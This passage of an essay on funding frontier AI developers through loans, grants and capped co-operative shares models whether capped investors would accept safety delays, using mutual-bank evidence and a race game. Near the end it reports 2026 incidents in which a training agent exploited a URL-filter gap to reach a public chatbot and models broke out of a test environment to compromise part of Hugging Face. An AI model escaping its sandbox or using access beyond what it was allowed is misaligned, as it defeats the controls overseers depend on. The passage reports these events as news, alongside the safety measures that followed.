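A loan is a form of capped capital. The lender gets her money back with interest, has no vote, and gains nothing more if the borrower becomes ten times as valuable. The £100,000 limit does not apply to loans, and under current guidance the FCA lets the market set the interest rate a society pays on them.

Lenders face the same arithmetic as shareholders, however. If a lender wants 5 per cent and thinks there is a one-in-ten chance of losing the whole loan within a year, she must charge:

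1.05 ÷ 0.9 − 1 = 16.7 per cent

At a 5 per cent chance of success, the interest rate on a one-year loan would be 2,000 per cent. Nobody lends on those terms, so new ventures sell shares. A borrower can lower the rate by pledging something the lender could sell. Housing associations pledge houses, which keep their value for decades, but AI chips become outdated within a few years.

A borrower also owes interest whether or not it has a product to sell. On $100 billion borrowed at 8 per cent, a developer would owe $8 billion a year, roughly all the cash Anthropic's operations were producing in early 2026. OpenAI was using up cash and would have had to borrow more to pay the interest. EconoTimes notes that OpenAI more often buys its own chips and servers, while Anthropic relies more on rented capacity. Renting avoids some borrowing, but a contract that Anthropic cannot cancel commits it to regular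 payments much as a loan would.

Lenders gain control when the borrower is in difficulty. If a borrower misses a payment, the lender can usually demand the whole loan and go to court, whereas a shareholder in a society may have to wait years for her money if the board suspends withdrawals. Creditors took most of the Co-operative Bank in 2013, although none of them had a vote in the Co-operative Group. A developer that held back a dangerous model for six months might miss its loan payments as a result. To borrow and still be free to wait, it would need a large cash reserve or a loan agreement that suspended payments during a safety delay, which lenders would charge for.

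A convertible loan lets the lender later exchange the debt for shares. This gives her part of any large gain in an ordinary start-up, but it would give her very little in a society because the FCA applies its usual guidance to the new shares.

### Grants and public money

Donors do not require any particular value of m, so grants suit the stage at which a developer is most likely to fail. OpenAI began with them. Donors might pay for the first experiments, but almost none could pay for the computing contracts that follow. The British public gives about £15 billion a year to charities of every kind, and OpenAI's loss in a single quarter is more than half that amount.

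Governments could fund frontier AI. They already buy computers for researchers, though on a much smaller scale. Isambard-AI in Bristol cost £225 million, and the British government has promised up to £750 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh. OpenAI lost enough in the third quarter to pay for 11 of the Edinburgh machines. Only a few governments could fund a frontier developer alone, and they would have to weigh the spending against hospitals and defence every year.

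A state can also guarantee a developer's loans. Lenders then charge less interest because taxpayers bear the loss if the developer fails. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, suggested in November 2025 that a federal guarantee could make chips cheaper to finance, but after criticism she said the company was not seeking one. Because a guarantee moves risk to taxpayers without reducing it, they would deserve something in return, and a cap on private investors' gains would be an obvious condition.

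Public funding gives the government some control over how an organisation is run. Housing associations have no shareholders pressing for profit, but the government that subsidises them also regulates their rents. From 2016 it made them cut most rents by 1 per cent a year for four years, which left them with less money for new homes than they had planned. A government that funded an AI developer could insist on careful testing, but it could also demand a military system quickly or press for a release before an election. Its priorities might change after the next election.

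## Whether capped investors would accept decisions taken for safety

If a frontier developer managed to sell capped shares, its investors would have less to gain from haste. Whether they would accept a delay depends largely on who is in danger, because a low cap gives them a strong reason to oppose gambles that could bankrupt the company, but almost no reason to oppose a product that harms other people without threatening their investment.

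### Three investors and one gamble

Suppose an AI developer can either test its next model thoroughly or rush it. If it tests thoroughly, a stake now worth 1 will certainly be worth 2. If it rushes, there is an even chance that the stake will be worth 6 or that the model will fail badly enough to close the company, leaving the stake worth nothing.

One investor has no cap. Another can receive up to 100 times her stake. A third is a society member, who is owed her money back plus a year's interest at 5 per cent, or 1.05. If each cares only about her average return, they choose as follows:

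| Investor | Cautious plan | Fast plan, on average | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 2 | 3 | Fast |
| Cap of 100 times | 2 | 3 | Fast |
| Society member owed 1.05 | 1.05 | 0.525 | Cautious |

The society member gets nothing extra when the stake is worth 6, so the fast plan only halves her chance of being paid. The cap of 100 times has no effect, because neither plan comes near it.

A cap doesn't have to be as low as a society's to change the choice. An investor prefers caution when:

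chance of success × (the cap or 6, whichever is lower) < (the cap or 2, whichever is lower)

If the fast plan has even odds of success, the cautious plan pays more on average to an investor with any cap below 4. An investor with a cap of 3, for example, gets 2 from the cautious plan and an average of 1.5 from the fast one.

A cap's effect on an investor's choices depends on how it compares with the current value of her stake, not with what she paid. Suppose the investor with the cap of 100 times bought early and her stake is already worth 60 times what she paid. The cautious plan would raise it to 120 times, of which she could keep 100. The fast plan would have an even chance of raising it to 360 times or reducing it to nothing, so on average she would get 50. She now prefers the cautious plan, and would have done so since her stake passed 25 times what she paid. A high cap therefore starts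 to restrain investors only late in a company's growth, and OpenAI removed its caps at about the stage when some of its first investors might have felt that restraint.

### When a cap discourages spending on safety

Safety work can be a gamble too. Weiss imagines a startup worth $100 million with two equal owners, whose managers want to add a safety feature. There is an even chance that the feature will raise the company's value to $120 million, by heading off lawsuits, or lower it to $90 million, because it costs more than it saves. On average the company gains $5 million and the public is safer. What an owner stands to gain depends on her cap:

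| Cap on one owner's half | Without the feature | With the feature, on average | Financial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $50 million | $52.5 million | For |
| $50 million | $50 million | $47.5 million | Against |
| $5 million | $5 million | $5 million | None |

An owner whose cap is close to the present value of her stake can lose but not gain from the feature, so she has a reason to vote against it. An owner with a very low cap gets $5 million whatever happens, so even a slight concern for the public could lead her to support it.

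A member of a long-established society, with large reserves behind her shares, resembles the owner with the $5 million cap. A member of a new AI society may be closer to the owner with the $50 million cap, because a society worth only what its members paid in has no reserves to absorb a loss. She would oppose a reckless launch because she could lose money on it, and she might oppose an expensive safety programme for the same reason.

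Weiss also doubts that caps affect the investors who matter most to AI companies. Deals involving corporate investors supplied 89.7 per cent of the money invested in generative AI startups in 2023, according to figures compiled that October. He cites a survey of 79 corporate venture funds in which only 11 per cent put financial aims ahead of strategic ones, such as early access to a startup's technology. If early access is worth as much to a software company as its stake, a cap on the stake still leaves the company plenty of reason to press for speed.

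### When the harm falls on other people

Now suppose the fast plan is no longer a gamble for the developer. Releasing the model at once makes a stake of 1 worth 3, while waiting makes it worth 2. The model helps criminals break into power companies' computers, but nobody can trace the attacks to the developer, so its customers stay and no one sues.

The uncapped investor would give up a third of her money by waiting. The society member gets 1.05 either way, so she has no reason to demand the release and no financial reason to stop it.

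In the example, she would have more reason to oppose waiting if it had a 10 per cent chance of bankrupting the company. She would have more reason to support it if waiting were safe but there were a 20 per cent chance that the victims would trace an attack to the developer and win enough in court to bankrupt it.

| Situation | No cap: release | No cap: wait | Society member: release | Society member: wait |
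|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither choice endangers the company | 3 | 2 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Waiting has a 10% chance of bankrupting it | 3 | 1.8 | 1.05 | 0.945 |
| Release has a 20% chance of bankrupting it | 2.4 | 2 | 0.84 | 1.05 |

The uncapped investor always prefers release. The society member prefers release if waiting threatens the company's survival, and waiting if release threatens it.

Acting on her conscience also costs the society member much less. On a stake of £10,000, supporting a delay costs the uncapped investor £10,000 if the delay is safe for the company, and £12,000 if it might bankrupt the company. It costs the society member nothing if the delay is safe, and £1,050 if it is not. People who already care a little about strangers are far more likely to act on that concern when it costs them little, though a cap does not make anyone care.

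The lawsuit example suggests that capped shares would work best alongside strict liability laws. A 20 per cent risk of ruin was enough to change the society member's mind, but the uncapped investor would have needed a risk of more than a third. Liability is limited, though, because a company cannot pay out more than it has. The member loses at most the money she is owed, whether an attack costs the public £1 billion or £100 billion.

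### How mutual banks and insurers behave

Banks and insurers offer the best test of the claim about gambles, because mutuals and shareholder-owned firms have competed in the same markets for generations. Like society members, the savers or policyholders who own a mutual care a lot about whether it can pay them but gain little from very large profits.

Benjamin Esty, a finance scholar at Harvard, studied American thrifts, the savings institutions that traditionally financed home loans. Some were mutuals and others had shareholders. In the 1980s Congress let thrifts invest more freely, while the government still insured their deposits. The shareholders of a weak thrift could therefore keep the profits of a successful gamble and leave most of the losses of a failed one to the insurance fund. In *Organizational Form and Risk Taking in the Savings and Loan Industry* (1997), Esty found that thrifts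 with shareholders had more variable profits than mutual ones. Thrifts that converted from mutual to shareholder ownership then bought riskier assets, and their profits became more variable.

The conversions are useful evidence because they allow a comparison of the same institution under two kinds of ownership. But thrifts chose whether to convert, and one that already planned to take more risk had good reason to convert, because selling shares would raise the money. Schrand and Unal's *Hedging and Coordinated Risk Management* (1998) finds that converted thrifts took on more risk from borrowers who might not repay, while reducing their exposure to changes in interest rates. They apparently took more risk where they expected to profit from it, as shareholders would want, rather than simply becoming careless.

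Studies of American property insurers have also found that mutuals take less risk than shareholder-owned insurers. Lamm-Tennant and Starks, in *Stock versus Mutual Ownership Structures* (1993), found that claims varied more relative to premiums at shareholder-owned insurers, which also wrote more of their business in riskier types of insurance and riskier states. Ho, Lai and Lee (2013) found that mutuals took less risk in both their underwriting and their investments.

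Lee, Mayers and Smith came closer to isolating the effect of ownership in *Guaranty Funds and Risk-Taking* (1997). American states set up funds at different times to pay the claims of failed insurers, paid for mainly by the surviving insurers. Once a state had a fund, an insurer could take more risk at others' expense. After the funds appeared, insurers owned by shareholders, who could keep the gains, moved into riskier investments. Mutuals had the same opportunity but showed no similar change.

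For banks, economists often use a measure called the z-score:

z = (capital as a percentage of assets + average return on assets) ÷ standard deviation of that return

The score is the number of standard deviations a bank's return would have to fall before losses used up its capital. A co-operative bank with capital of 8 per cent, an average return of 0.5 per cent and a standard deviation of 0.5 would score 17. A commercial bank with capital of 10 per cent, an average return of 1 per cent and a standard deviation of 1 would score only 11, although it is more profitable and has more capital.

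Hesse and Čihák's International Monetary Fund working paper *Cooperative Banks and Financial Stability* (2007) found a similar pattern among more than 16,000 banks in 29 countries. Co-operative banks had lower profits and less capital than commercial banks, but their returns varied so much less that they were more stable overall. Iannotta, Nocera and Sironi (2007) compared 181 large European banks between 1999 and 2004 and found that mutual banks had better loans and safer assets than both private and state-owned banks. Becchetti, Ciciretti and Paolantonio (2016) extended the comparison past the 2008 crisis and found that co-operative banks held fewer derivatives and had steadier earnings.

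None of this proves that limited gains cause the caution. A mutual also has to be careful because it cannot easily sell shares after a bad year, and its managers seldom hold share options that reward risk-taking. The averages also hide some bad failures. The Co-operative Bank, owned by a co-operative, nearly collapsed in 2013, and Dunfermline Building Society failed in 2009 after lending heavily on commercial property. Still, the same difference appears in several countries and two industries, so it is reasonable to expect owners with capped returns to dislike risks that could ruin an AI developer.

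These studies measure risk to the firm's own profits and survival, so they cannot show whether mutuals do less harm to other people. The electric co-operatives that serve much of rural America offer a rough test, because their customers own them and nobody buys into one for a capital gain. Yet they have long drawn a larger share of their power from coal than the United States as a whole. This is partly because many built their plants around 1980, when federal law discouraged new gas-fired ones. But members also save money on cheap power while people elsewhere breathe much of the pollution, and customer ownership evidently did not solve that problem.

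### A six-month delay at an AI society

Suppose a co-operative society has built a frontier model on a small budget. Its members are 20 investment funds, 400 staff, and 50,000 small businesses that use its models. The businesses have put in £1,000 each, a total of £50 million, at up to 5 per cent interest. The funds have put in £450 million as non-user investors, at up to 12 per cent. The society has £90 million in cash.

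A week before launch, the society's testers find that its new model can help an amateur break into a power company's computers. They need six months to fix the problem. The society earns £20 million a month from its existing model and spends £30 million, and the new model would add £15 million a month in sales.

If the society releases the model now, it makes £5 million a month. If it waits six months for the fix, it loses £10 million a month and ends with £30 million. If it also loses a fifth of its sales to rivals at the start of the wait, it ends with £6 million, and if it loses a quarter, it runs out of money just as the fix is ready.

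The executives and the board normally make safety decisions without asking the members, and the law does not require them to wait for members' approval. The International Cooperative Alliance's principles include concern for the community, pursued through policies that members approve, so the board could defend a safety decision more easily if members had already adopted a policy on dangerous models.

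The funds have supplied nine tenths of the share capital but hold 20 of the 50,420 votes, and the FCA expects the society's rules to restrict even those. A representative of the funds on the board could argue for release but could not force it.

If the society stopped paying interest for the six months, a fund with £22.5 million invested would miss £1.35 million. The terms of its shares would determine whether it ever got that money. The fund mainly wants the society to survive. It could accept the delay if the £30 million forecast looked reliable, but would probably demand a release if a quarter of the customers seemed ready to leave.

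Capped shares are less likely to make a developer patient when its investors are also its users, because users gain mainly from the product. During the six-month delay, each business would lose £25 in interest on its £1,000. If the new model is worth £200 a month more to each business than its price, the delay would also cost each one £1,200, or 48 times the lost interest. A cap on share interest does nothing to reduce this second loss. In a user co-operative, the strongest pressure for release could therefore come from the members its rules are designed to protect.

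Some users would disagree, particularly those that would lose power in an attack. Users who wanted the release would also have trouble forcing it. At a turnout of 5 per cent, they would need about 1,260 votes to pass an ordinary motion. Even if it passed, the society's rules might make it advisory, and a new board might take office only after the fix was finished.

A community benefit society would suit this decision better. Its directors could count the power company's customers among the people they serve.

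Most of the staff would want the society to stay solvent, because their jobs depend on it. Some might leave for a rival that offers uncapped shares, as OpenAI's staff threatened to leave for Microsoft in November 2023. Others might resign if the board released a model they knew was dangerous. The staff are also the only members likely to know about the test result at the time, which gives them more influence over the decision than their 400 votes alone would.

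The society's best protection is that its board can stop members from withdrawing their money in a panic. If users could withdraw freely, they could take out £50 million of the £90 million in cash, and the society would be bankrupt in about four months even if no customer left. The board would have little choice but to suspend withdrawals, because a society losing £10 million a month has no trading surplus from which to repay shares. The FCA expects directors to monitor withdrawals and to consider an annual limit on them, so a well-run society would have these controls before the crisis. But a suspension would make new shares hard to sell, and users could still cancel their subscriptions.

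The board would probably look for a compromise. OpenAI and Anthropic have released some models to selected partners first, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). If the society could safely sell the model to a few vetted customers, including power companies, and earn £5 million a month, it would halve its losses and finish the six months with £60 million.

### Rivals with no cap

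The society's restraint does the public little good if a rival releases an equally dangerous model two months later, because the amateur will use that model instead. The society's six-month delay then postpones the attack by only two months, though that may still be valuable, since power companies could use the time to repair their systems.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the developers' position to a well-known problem in game theory, in which two parties would both be better off co-operating but each gains by breaking ranks. Suppose that two developers have to choose between waiting and releasing. The table gives the value of a stake of 1 in either of them, first for an uncapped investor and then for a society member owed 1.05:

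| What the two developers do | Uncapped investor | Society member |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 3 | 1.05 |
| Both release | 2 | 1.05 |
| Hers releases and the other waits | 5 | 1.05 |
| Hers waits and the other releases | 1 | 1 |

An uncapped investor wants her company to release whether or not its rival does. If the rival waits, she gets 5 from releasing and 3 from waiting, and if the rival releases, she gets 2 from releasing and 1 from waiting. If investors like her control both companies, both release and each investor gets 2, although each would have got 3 if both had waited.

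A society member gains nothing if her society releases while its rival waits, and loses only 5% (£500 on £10,000) if her society waits while the rival releases. A society could therefore be a reliable partner in an agreement to slow down. But an uncapped rival knows that the society will probably wait, and does best by releasing. If waiting alone would bankrupt the society, the member could lose everything she is owed, so she wants her society to release too.

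Caps at one or two companies would therefore do little good, and Fried and Reiter argue the same about mission guardians. A cap on every developer would remove the investors' reason to race, but managers who wanted to be first and governments might still race.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" level, it requires safeguards even during development. But The Decoder reported in 2025 that OpenAI may adjust these requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided that the overall risk does not rise. That limit on overall risk is sensible but hard to apply, because each new release can appear to add little risk to what is already available.

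### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

OpenAI paused work on its most capable models in September 2026, even though it had no cap on returns. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), an AI agent in a training run on 20 September was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, without live internet access. It found a gap in the filter that controls which web addresses a computer can look up, and used it to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and stopped letting them use software tools until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further.

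OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, reports that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks in the summer, after its models broke out of a test environment and compromised part of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company kept its products and other research running. OpenAI also introduced a rule that staff must halt a training run if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a safety alert is false.

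OpenAI later said that the September pause had "a real competitive cost" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). It gave no figure, but a rough estimate is possible. If investors want 10 per cent a year and the pause delayed everything OpenAI does by 11 days, it cost them about 0.3 per cent of the company's value, or about $4 billion at the $1.25 trillion valuation reported in November. A six-month delay would cost about 5 per cent, or roughly $60 billion, not counting any customers who left for good.

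On these figures, even a purely selfish investor with no cap should have supported the pause if it removed more than a 0.3 per cent chance of a disaster that would destroy the company. An agent that gets onto the internet without permission could plausibly create a risk of that size, through lawsuits or a government order to shut down. The same investor should support a six-month delay only if it removed more than a 5 per cent chance of such a disaster. If the disaster would hurt only other people, this investor would not support a delay of either length, however likely the disaster was.

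The pause is good evidence that a developer with uncapped returns can stop briefly, at least when its investors cannot dismiss the board and the danger also threatens the company. It is much weaker evidence about the case at the AI society, because OpenAI halted work on models in training rather than withholding a finished product that customers were waiting to buy, and it stopped for 11 days rather than six months.

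A cap would have made a difference mainly in a longer pause. A society member with £10,000 in shares at 5 per cent interest stands to lose £15 over eleven days and £250 over six months, which is little as long as the society survives. An uncapped investor's losses grow with the length of the delay and the value of the company.

OpenAI would address the cost of stopping by binding its rivals as well. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose that developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass human abilities, and that each show it has adequate safeguards before passing a limit. They also credit competition with driving progress and preventing a concentration of power. Constantin points out that they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers kept to it, or what would happen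 to a developer that broke it.
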